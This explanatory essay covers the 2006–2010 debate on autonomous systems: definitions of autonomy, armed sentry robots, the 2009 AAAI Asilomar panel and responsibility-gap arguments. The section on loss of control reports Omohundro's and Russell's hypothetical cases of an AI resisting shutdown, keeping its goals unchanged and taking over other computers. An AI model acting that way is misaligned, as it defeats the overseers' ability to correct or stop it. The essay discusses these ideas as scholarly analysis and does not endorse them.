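# Legal and Ethical Limits on Machines Making Independent Decisions: The Expert Debate of the Late 2000s

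## What did experts in the late 2000s mean by a machine that decides for itself?

An autonomous system is a machine that adapts or learns and acts without a human choosing each action. Between about 2006 and 2010, AI researchers, roboticists, engineers, philosophers and lawyers debated whether such machines should make decisions alone, who would be responsible for any harm they caused, and where to set limits. Armed robots were the most contentious case, and the US Army and Navy funded research on the ethics of using them. Engineers in Britain focused more on driverless cars and machines that look after people at home. A panel of AI researchers in California discussed the broader concern that people might lose control of computer systems.

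The word "autonomous" caused trouble because philosophers already used it in a stronger sense than roboticists did. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who worked on armed robots for the Army, explained the difference in a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), parts of which come from his 2009 book. To a philosopher, an autonomous robot would have free will and moral agency. Arkin thought that no robot had either, or would for a long time. To a roboticist, the word means only that people have handed some decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. The reports of the late 2000s mostly use the roboticist's sense, but they differ on which machines count as autonomous.

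### Where to draw the line

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009) came out of a roundtable that brought together people from medicine, transport, defence, computing and finance. It sorts machines into four grades, by how much control a human has:

- Controlled systems leave a human in full or partial control, as an ordinary car does.
- Supervised systems do what an operator has instructed. The example is a programmed lathe.
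- Automatic systems carry out fixed functions without an operator, like a lift.
- Autonomous systems adapt, learn and can make "decisions".

The Academy gave no example for the autonomous grade, and it put "decisions" in quotation marks. It also wrote that the grades lie on a continuum with no fixed distinction between them, and that human involvement shrinks as autonomy grows. That describes the move from a car to a lathe to a lift well enough, but it is less convincing for the move from a lift to an autonomous system. A lift no longer needs an operator, so an autonomous system must differ from it mainly in being able to learn.

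Learning matters because it makes a machine harder to predict. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report from California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) argued that if designers could foresee what a robot would learn, they would program it in instead. The Academy, however, reasoned that past inputs and operation largely determine what an autonomous system does, so in some circumstances the machine might be more predictable than a person.

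Lin and colleagues defined a machine as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation. This definition does not require the machine to learn. They anticipated the objection that every computer is under external control because every program has a programmer, so they did not count programmers and designers as external control. A robot can therefore be autonomous even if its design fixes in advance what it will do in any given conditions.

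Lin and colleagues defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means at least appearing to deliberate. A remote-controlled toy car fails the test because its owner makes every decision, and a landmine fails because triggering a pressure switch isn't thinking. One technical account, however, measures autonomy by how long a machine runs before it checks back with a human, which gives a landmine infinite autonomy. Lin and colleagues rejected that result as incoherent in an appendix, but they wrote in their survey of weapons that mines "may be considered as autonomous", a small inconsistency that shows how unsettled the vocabulary was.

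The Georgia Tech group needed definitions that the public could use, because it was running an online survey about lethal robots for the US Army Research Office. In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007), Arkin and Moshkina defined a "robot acting as an extension of a human soldier" as one under a human's direct authority, including authority over lethal force. An "autonomous robot" needs a human only to set its mission at a high level, and makes its own decisions after that, including decisions to kill. Moshkina and Arkin reported the results later that year in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, where they said the distinction lies in who controls the robot's actions. Neither definition depends on whether the robot learns or how long it operates unattended.

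### One sentry gun, several verdicts

Whether the SGR-A1 counts as a machine that decides for itself depends on the definition used. Samsung Techwin developed this stationary gun for the South Korean army to replace manned sentry posts in the Demilitarized Zone, the fortified strip between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that the gun's cameras, heat and motion detectors and pattern-recognition software can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. The SGR-A1 can also call out a warning and recognise a gesture of surrender. Its machine gun has a range of up to 800 metres.

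Sources disagree about who can fire the gun. Lin and colleagues wrote that either a soldier or the robot itself could do it. Samsung said the robot could not. In 2007 the company insisted that a person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button, and in 2010 a spokesman repeated that the robots could not fire automatically. The leader of the Samsung team had also said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting. Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make it instead, though the word "should" is weak evidence for that. Other reports supported his view, but he admitted that nobody outside could be sure. Human Rights Watch (2012) described a gun that fires if a human grants the command, and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

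If Samsung was right that a soldier has to order each shot, the gun is an extension of that soldier under the Georgia Tech definitions, and it falls within the Academy's controlled or supervised grades. Lin and colleagues would still call it a robot with a degree of autonomy, because it finds and tracks people unaided.

If the automatic mode exists and someone switches it on, the gun becomes an autonomous robot in Georgia Tech's terms, and its firing is autonomous for Lin and colleagues too. On the Academy's scheme, it is arguably still only automatic, because it carries out a fixed function and none of these accounts mentions it learning anything. That would put a gun that shoots people without human approval in the same grade as a lift. The Academy was writing mainly about cars and home care, and its grades are a poor guide to weapons. In the sense that matters for the military debate,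 an "autonomous weapon" is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, whether or not it learns.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who work on weapons often describe the same differences by a human's place in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack and firing. With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for someone to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless the person watching it vetoes the action. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without human involvement.

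Samsung says the SGR-A1 keeps a human in the loop, since the robot raises the alarm and then waits for permission to fire. Velez-Green thought it could also run with a human on the loop, and that there were military reasons to want this. An operator overseeing several guns might not keep up with waves of attackers, and a sniper could escape in the moment it takes to give permission. He said a gun that was shooting the wrong people could be stopped by a remote signal or a switch on the machine, but conceded that the operator would probably be too late to save the first victims. The usefulness of a veto therefore depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Lin and colleagues asked how much time designers should allow, but did not answer the question.

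Some weapons already left people very little time to intervene. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles that have got through other defences, searches for a target, tracks it, evaluates the threat, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target. In automatic mode it does all of this without waiting for a person. The Navy used that mode only as a last defence against incoming missiles, but the Army had adopted a version to protect troops and facilities in Iraq, where debris could land on civilians. Moshkina and Arkin expected designers to keep moving humans "further and further out of the loop".

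It's not always clear which loop people mean when they use the loop terms. In the UNODA chapter, Arkin wrote that even with an autonomous robot a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because a commander defines the mission. In Velez-Green's usage, the same robot has nobody in the loop, because no one approves the shot. Both descriptions can be true, so a promise to keep a human in the loop means little until somebody specifies which decision the human makes. In 2012 a US defence advisory board recommended that the Pentagon abandon the debate over levels of autonomy.

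### Two rules from the laws of war

No definition of autonomy settles what an armed robot would have to get right. Two requirements of the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality requires that the civilian harm they expect not be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect.

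Distinction requires a machine to classify people as combatants or civilians. The SGR-A1 mostly avoids this problem because Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human in the Demilitarized Zone as an enemy, presuming that only combatants would come within its range. People who surrender are an exception, so the gun has software for recognising raised hands. Velez-Green accepted that the same programming would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally pose no military threat.

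Proportionality requires judging how much one thing is worth in terms of another. Lin and colleagues imagined a robot that declines to launch a missile at a house because it calculates that the civilians inside greatly outnumber the insurgents. Comparing those numbers is not enough to make such a decision, because the value of the target also matters.

Lin and colleagues used "proportionality" for a different idea, that an army should use no more force than its goal needs. In their example, an army may use artillery to drive an enemy off a hillside, but not a nuclear weapon. They discuss weighing civilian deaths against military gain under double effect, an old ethical doctrine that an act may be permissible even if the actor foresees a bad effect. The actor must not intend the bad effect or use it as a means, and the good effect must be desirable enough to compensate for it. A robot could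 follow the minimal-force rule and still kill far too many bystanders for a minor target.

### What the machines could do

The armed robots then in service were far from able to make these judgements. Lin and colleagues found in 2008 that many American military robots could navigate, hold a position or scout on their own, but relied on human supervision to use deadly force. No deployed system had full autonomy "in a wide context".

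The Predator, an unmanned aircraft that can carry Hellfire missiles, is the best-known case. It could fly itself towards coordinates, but a remote operator in Nevada or Germany made the final decision to release a missile. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) still described Predators as close to machines that can kill autonomously. This was fair in that the aircraft already found its own way and carried the weapon, but it left out the hard part, choosing whom to attack.

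SWORDS was a tracked ground robot that weighed about 150 pounds and could carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or anti-tank rockets. It too could steer itself by satellite positioning, but a soldier fired its weapons from a safe distance. In April 2008, news reports claimed that the US military had grounded several of these robots in Iraq because they had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. According to later reports, this was untrue and the only malfunctions had occurred before deployment. A semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army did malfunction in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers.

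Lin and colleagues worried that political pressure would make such failures more likely. The US Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. An unmanned vehicle isn't necessarily autonomous, since a person can steer it remotely, but Lin and colleagues thought the deadlines might encourage a rush to deploy.

Driverless cars were in some ways further along. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had held three races for them since 2004. In 2005 the cars had to cross part of the Mojave desert, over terrain their designers didn't know, following only a list of coordinates. The 2007 race took place in a mock town with signal lights and other vehicles, and the cars had to obey traffic laws. No human chose each turn or stop, so at least in selecting actions, these cars fit the Academy's top grade better than any weapon then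 in service. In 2009 the Royal Academy of Engineering judged that more autonomous road vehicles were technically possible but could not be insured without a legal framework.

A more domestic example lay behind talk of "self-sufficient" machines. In June 2009 Willow Garage, a robotics company in Silicon Valley, demonstrated a robot that could open doors, find electrical sockets and plug itself in to recharge. The New York Times captioned its photograph of the robot "Servant now, master later?" Two small wheeled robots that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built around 1950 could already recharge themselves, using simple reflexes and no planning. The newer robot's advance was that it could find its way around a building, and recharging without human help is very different from choosing its own purposes.

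### Main meetings and reports

Lin and colleagues recorded the conferences of 2008, and The New York Times gave the date of the Asilomar meeting.

- **2006:** The US Army Surgeon General's Office reports on battlefield ethics among American troops in Iraq.
- **2007:** The US Department of Defense publishes its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*. Arkin issues a preliminary report on building ethical rules into armed robots.
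- **June 2007:** Arkin and Moshkina publish the design of their survey at a conference in Las Vegas.
- **27 October 2007:** The Georgia Tech survey closes.
- **January 2008:** A conference at Stanford University on technology in wartime includes a session on robot ethics.
- **Late February 2008:** The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, holds a conference on the ethics of autonomous military systems.
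- **July 2008:** A computing and philosophy conference at Indiana University devotes much of its programme to robot ethics.
- **2008:** Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen publish *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong.
- **20 December 2008:** Lin, Bekey and Abney complete their report for the US Navy.
- **25 February 2009:** A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence meets at Asilomar, California.
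- **Spring 2009:** Arkin's book on governing lethal behaviour in autonomous robots appears.
- **August 2009:** The Royal Academy of Engineering publishes *Autonomous Systems*.

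## What did the 2009 panel of AI researchers at Asilomar conclude?

The panel thought it unlikely that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. It wanted AI researchers to spend more effort on nearer-term problems such as privacy, criminal misuse and legal liability. It called for research and public outreach but proposed no binding limit on AI work. Many people who read about the meeting in newspapers got a different impression.

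Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the study in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI. He told The New York Times that the society would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because those who worried about intelligent machines were getting louder. He was also sceptical of the enthusiasts, saying that "technologists are replacing religion" and comparing their ideas to the Rapture.

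Under his broad terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, the panel was to consider the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It was also to reflect on the value of research guidelines and of policies that might constrain how autonomous systems behave, though it never proposed any limits.

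Horvitz chaired the 25-member panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The other members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind one of the driverless cars in the 2005 desert race. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that nobody had attended from machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral rules or judgement into machines. Their absence was a gap because the panel had a subgroup on ethics.

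### Why they met at Asilomar

After several months of email and phone calls, the members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on Monterey Bay in California. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained that they chose it mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".

Horvitz and Selman also liked the symbolism of Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for moving genes between organisms. The biologists had halted certain experiments over worries about biohazards, and their meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same social responsibility and to write something as crisp and digestible as the biologists' report.

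The chairs added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem, with a moratorium recently in force, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing. The chairs still saw reasons to hold the study. Real-world uses of AI were spreading faster, people were relying more on automation, and toolkits were giving developers outside the research community access to sophisticated methods. The public was also becoming more interested in radical outcomes. Some panelists thought the urgency was mostly a perception among non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity is Near*.

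In slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later pointed to another difference: the DNA experiments had posed immediate risks to researchers and the public, and physical containment greatly reduced them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, he thought, but restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder because face recognition already existed and driverless cars need autonomous systems.

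Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told The New York Times that if scientists wait too long to engage the public, the two sides become entrenched and talk past each other, as they had over genetically modified food. This was a reason to act early even without any immediate danger.

Sources give different dates for the meeting. The New York Times gave 25 February 2009, and Fondazione Bassetti's *Will machines outsmart humans* (2009) repeated it. The chairs wrote only "end of February". The caption to the group photograph, on AAAI's page and on Horvitz's page about the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives 21–22 February. These dates are probably right, because they fell on a weekend and the caption comes from the organisers. The photograph shows 19 of the 25 members.

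### Pace, concerns and control

David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on long-term fears. The subgroup reviewed popular predictions, from Ray Kurzweil's utopian "technological singularity" to stories about robots that escape human control. Its members felt that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on these extremes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI.

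The subgroup also looked at the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about this, a coming singularity, and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

The panelists thought that more research would be valuable on methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, which would help researchers estimate how likely and how dangerous each was. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists".

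The interim report doesn't contain that rationale. Its closest thing to an argument is the remark about disappointing progress. Slow progress is a reason to expect very capable machines to be a long way off, but it has no bearing on whether people could control them once they existed. It's also a little odd to reassure the public about an event while calling for research to define it and estimate its likelihood.

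The panelists did not all agree, and the subgroup's own chair, McAllester, was one of the dissenters. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow talked to him that summer and described his views in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009). McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that later an "AI chain reaction" would begin, in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself. He wouldn't commit to a date, but he said it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Barbara Grosz, another panel member, later listed "differences of opinion" about loss of control among the panel's findings, in her slides on the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Selman remembered a general feeling that the field needed careful study but that there was no great urgency to act.

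### Shorter-term challenges

Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on nearer-term problems, which included privacy. Researchers had already found ways for organisations to personalise services while protecting privacy, and the subgroup wanted researchers to intensify this work.

The panel also wanted machines to work better with people, with "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control" and the ability to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. These proposals matter for keeping a human on the loop, because a supervisor can only intervene usefully if they can tell what the machine is about to do and how uncertain its conclusions are, and if it hands over control in time.

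The last topic was malicious use by criminals, organisations and hostile governments. The subgroup imagined malware that would learn about a person or an organisation over a long period and then secretly harm them. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had done this yet, but they thought it wise to start research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

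### Ethical and legal issues

David Waltz of Columbia University chaired the subgroup on ethics and law. It considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical therapy and the targeting of weapons. Its members asked whether existing law was adequate for such systems, and who would be liable when one caused unforeseen harm. The interim report leaves both questions open.

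The subgroup also discussed machines that look and behave more and more like people, especially ones that appear to care but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated such a system, which asked patients about their symptoms and used an animated face to offer sympathy to a mother whose child had diarrhoea. One physician praised the idea of a machine that responds to emotion, telling Horvitz, "I have no time for that." The remark also shows why the subgroup was uneasy, since a machine could end up supplying the sympathy that a busy doctor doesn't.

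The subgroup recommended more research on all of these issues and said that ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars should be involved. It took no position on whether a machine should ever be allowed to choose a human target.

### The newspaper version

Horvitz, Selman and six other panelists first presented the study in public on 15 July 2009, according to IJCAI's conference programme, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The New York Times published John Markoff's article about it ten days later. The interim report did not come out until August, so Markoff had no published findings to work from. His account differs in emphasis from the chairs'.

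| Topic | The New York Times, July 2009 | Horvitz and Selman, August 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on research | Scientists are "debating whether there should be limits on research" that might lead to loss of control | They propose none, and ask for more research |
| Robots that kill | Researchers agreed that these "are either already here or will be soon" | They mention the targeting of weapons once, as an example of a high-stakes decision |
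| Malicious software | Some worms and viruses defy extermination and have reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence | Malware that learns about people is easy to imagine, but they know of none |
| Jobs | Researchers saw a legitimate concern that technology would destroy a widening range of jobs | They don't discuss job losses |
| Superintelligence | Researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences | They report overall scepticism |

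Markoff had grounds for writing about limits, since they were in the terms of reference. He also raised the idea of doing some research in a high-security laboratory, which would have been a real parallel with 1975. The "cockroach" comparison is more misleading. Cockroaches are known for being hard to kill, but a computer worm can be hard to delete even if it makes no intelligent decisions.

The article is also ambiguous about whether Tom Mitchell came round to the view of the future held by Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a technologist who had warned about intelligent machines. Mitchell said that he had gone in thinking they were "far off in their predictions", and that the meeting had made him want to speak out more. But the issue he singled out was the amount of data that organisations collect about people's lives.

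Markoff's article described a debate about limits, but some writers who retold it described a plan or a wish to impose them. Newser's *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans* (2009) stayed fairly close to the original, reporting that the researchers thought runaway superintelligence unlikely. The Week's *When robots outsmart us* said AAAI was "considering self-imposed limits on new technology". The website Anarchivism reposted the story and introduced it as the concerns of scientists who "want to slow or stop research into robotic autonomy".

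Arlidge (2009) went further in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, describing a "secret meeting to discuss limiting their research". The meeting was private, but the panelists had presented their work at a public conference by the time he wrote. He also reported that AI viruses were already helping criminals steal identities, whereas the chairs knew of no malware that used AI in the way they feared. According to Arlidge, some speakers wanted researchers to adopt Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. The chairs had only remarked that some existing research on controlling machines' behaviour resembled those laws.

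Arlidge also quoted Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, two British professors who weren't on the panel. Sharkey was campaigning against armed robots at the time, and Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that a press briefing he gave that August had also led to dramatic coverage. A reader of Arlidge's article could easily have mistaken Sharkey's warnings for the panel's.

According to some later summaries, the experts at the meeting said that machines could already find their own power and independently choose targets to attack. The claim about power fits the Willow Garage robot that could plug itself in. But Markoff's own example doesn't support the claim about targets, because he wrote that humans still controlled Predator drones remotely.

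Markoff's article misled at least one reader in the opposite direction. *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) is by a blogger who gathered from the article that the panel had looked only at near-term issues, which he thought didn't sound very interesting. Two weeks later he read the terms of reference, found them more ambitious than the article had suggested, and wrote that he was impressed.

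### Did a final report ever appear?

The panel's final report almost certainly never appeared. Markoff expected a report later in 2009. In August the chairs wrote in their interim report that the final report "has not yet been issued", and the 2012 reprint in the book *Singularity Hypotheses* has the same sentence. AAAI's page offers only the interim report and the slides from the July briefing, and Microsoft's research site lists only the interim report.

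The panel's conclusions can bear only limited weight because the interim report is a short summary by two people of what 25 people thought, without votes, dissents or detailed arguments. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, traced Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI back to the panel's study.

### The case for taking loss of control seriously

The panel was sceptical of an argument the statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design machines better than people can, including better versions of itself. Those could design better ones still, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was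 docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's argument covers how machines might become very capable, but not why they would be dangerous. Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, tried to explain the danger in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". The blog essay *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes his conclusion that "all advanced AI systems are likely to exhibit a number of basic drives".

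Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, later explained the reasoning in a set of slides. Whatever goal a machine has, it is more likely to succeed if it continues to exist, if nobody changes the goal, and if it has more computing power and money. One of Russell's examples is calculating pi. A machine designed to calculate as many digits as possible would have a reason to prevent a shutdown and take over other computers, even if it had no hostility toward anyone and nobody had programmed it to value either.

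Omohundro's argument applies only to a machine that understands its own situation well enough to see that a shutdown would defeat its goal, and that can do something about it. The machine's goal also has to differ from what people want, because a machine that fully shared human values would count the harm to people as a reason not to resist. No system in 2009 understood its situation that well, but Omohundro was making a claim about advanced systems, so the failings of existing machines don't refute him.

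Others reached similar conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky called for "friendly AI", and Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, cited a 2008 work by Yudkowsky among those arguing that AI could be extremely dangerous. Russell credited Omohundro and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom with explaining how capable machines with the wrong values could cause problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems". As a remedy, Omohundro proposed a science he called "utility engineering", which would let designers give a machine goals that lead to the results they want. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* lists a workshop in March 2009, soon after Asilomar, with talks called "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines" and "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All".

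Selman recalled that the warnings about risk had struck the panel as alarmist and had come from outside AI. The second point was only partly true. Omohundro, who had given such warnings, had worked in machine learning and machine vision. McAllester was on the panel, and *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes a newspaper article in which he called the singularity an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

### Reasons for doubt

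Sceptics outside the panel explained their views more fully than the panel did. Fortnow believed that there would never be a singularity because people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no machine can have. A commenter on his blog compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who thought that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. The comparison is a bit unkind, but Fortnow hadn't explained what people have that machines must lack. His objection also doesn't address Omohundro's argument, because a machine can pursue a goal competently without human self-awareness.

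Another commenter found a mathematical problem in Good's argument. Even if each machine designs a more intelligent one, the improvements may get smaller each time. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, for example, rises forever but never reaches 2. Good's argument requires the gains to stay large, and his definition doesn't guarantee that.

The same commenter questioned what "more intelligent" means. If machine A can design machine B, then in principle A can simulate B and do anything B can do, only more slowly. On this view, B is more intelligent only if speed counts. Speed surely counts in practice, since a plan that takes a thousand years to work out is useless. Some panelists wanted researchers to settle questions like these when they asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion.

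Other sceptics objected to the forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century. He thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed, and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or climate change. *Singular Simplicity*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, attacked the charts that singularity writers used as evidence. Nordmann attributed the sharp rise in productivity since about 1750 to the spread of capitalism, and argued that economic growth isn't the same as technological progress. Both objections are stronger against Kurzweil, who predicted a singularity in about 2045, than against Omohundro, whose argument doesn't depend on a date.

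The 2012 reprint of the interim report came with two replies. Itamar Arel, an AI researcher who had spoken at the March 2009 workshop, thought that the panel's views reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might still come in the not so distant future, so researchers should assume that human-level machines are plausible and ask how long people could control them. He warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularised the idea of the singularity, agreed with the panel about improving collaboration between people and machines, which he considered the most important way to get a good outcome.

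Experts disagreed less about limits than the newspapers implied. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* claims that the leaders of the movement worried about AI risk agreed with the sceptics' two recurring points, that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. The movement's leaders differed from the panel over when to start work on control. Omohundro thought the problem might become critical soon and wanted a new science to deal with it, while the panel preferred to refocus attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

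## Who is responsible when a machine's own decision does harm?

The Asilomar panel and the Royal Academy of Engineering both asked who would be liable if a machine caused unforeseen harm, and both left the question open. The Academy observed that many machines have an operator or designer who is directly responsible for how they work. But when an autonomous system injures somebody, it isn't clear whether to blame the designer, the manufacturer, the programmer or the user. Philosophers had been arguing about this since 2004, and two of them had concluded that it might be unfair to blame any of these people.

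### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do in normal use. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

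Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a 20-minute signal delay and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Society treats this as an accident and absorbs the cost.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns. The Academy's example of an automatic system was a lift, but some lifts already learned their building's traffic patterns and adjusted themselves. Matthias supposed that one of these lifts leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias also described a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery, and runs into a child.

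He thought that programmers lose control by degrees. In a conventional program, someone has written every instruction and can find and fix every mistake. An expert system stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which people can still read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so people can test the network but can't interpret the weights directly. A machine that uses reinforcement learning improves by trial and error and may keep learning while it works, so some errors are unavoidable. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program itself.

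Matthias used "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions that nobody controls well enough to take responsibility for. He thought society could no longer do without learning machines, so instead of banning them, he wanted to find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap.

Matthias's examples prove less than he claimed. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict that particular wait, but it could predict that a lift learning by trial and error would sometimes strand people. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers. He called this "a different point", but it may be the main one for the person on the 34th floor. He also dismissed statistics because a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But people take responsibility for statistical risks all the time, as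 a drug company does when it sells a medicine that it knows will harm a few patients, without knowing which ones.

### Sparrow's argument against killer robots

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error and nobody has confused its orders. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wants revenge for robot comrades. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

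1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
3. The programmers can't fairly answer for it, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
4. The officer can't either, because orders influence what the machine does but don't determine it.
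5. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it.
6. Nobody can fairly answer for the atrocity, so it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than one might expect, because he made moral responsibility central to his definition of autonomy. Lin and colleagues deliberately left it out of theirs. The robots Sparrow had in mind act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise them based on experience. He accepted that the "autonomous" weapons of 2007, such as cruise missiles that pick out a target on arrival, raised no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The Phalanx gun and the SGR-A1 would fall outside his argument for the same reason, even in automatic mode.

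Sparrow agreed that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but he didn't expect the requirement to last. Combat was getting faster than people can think, and an enemy could jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Once one country had weapons that could attack without approval, every other country would have a strong incentive to build them too.

He also thought that giving a human the final decision might not solve the problem. If a fighter pilot fires because a computer has wrongly labelled a moving icon as hostile, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame. This point has held up better than the one about a robot seeking revenge. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that armies mostly combine people with AI tools rather than fielding a single automated weapon, and that the law must change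 to avoid an accountability gap for targeting mistakes.

### Must someone answer for every death?

Sparrow defended his first premise partly on grounds of respect. He argued that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, their killers are treating them like vermin, and that bereaved relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. He also argued, on practical grounds, that war crimes trials need identifiable criminals and that armies would behave worse without such trials. He accepted that some accidents are no one's fault, but he objected to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thought anti-personnel mines were already such weapons.

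The two parts of this defence can conflict. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do, using it would still be wrong under the argument from respect, but the practical argument would now favour it. Sparrow would have to say that it is better for more civilians to die at the hands of people who can answer for it. Some people would accept that, but he couldn't also defend it by its consequences.

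Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denied that there is any gap to worry about. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. Either someone can trace the harm to a human, who is then responsible, or no one can, and the demand for a culprit is illegitimate. The argument is neat but a little hasty. Sparrow worried about exactly those cases in which victims have good reason to want an answer and nobody can give one. Telling victims that their demand is illegitimate doesn't show that creating the situation was acceptable.

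*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that machines haven't created a wholly new problem, since people often act without full knowledge or control and still hold one another responsible. But it criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies this practice. Its own explanation is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. On that view, blaming the officer who sent the robot could be reasonable even if her control was poor, because it would teach other officers to be careful.

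Oimann and Tollon (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of this disagreement to a dispute that predates the machines, over whether we hold people responsible because they already are, or whether they are responsible because of how we treat one another. Matthias and Sparrow took something like the first view. Anyone who starts from the second has more freedom to decide who should bear responsibility.

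### Programmers and commanders

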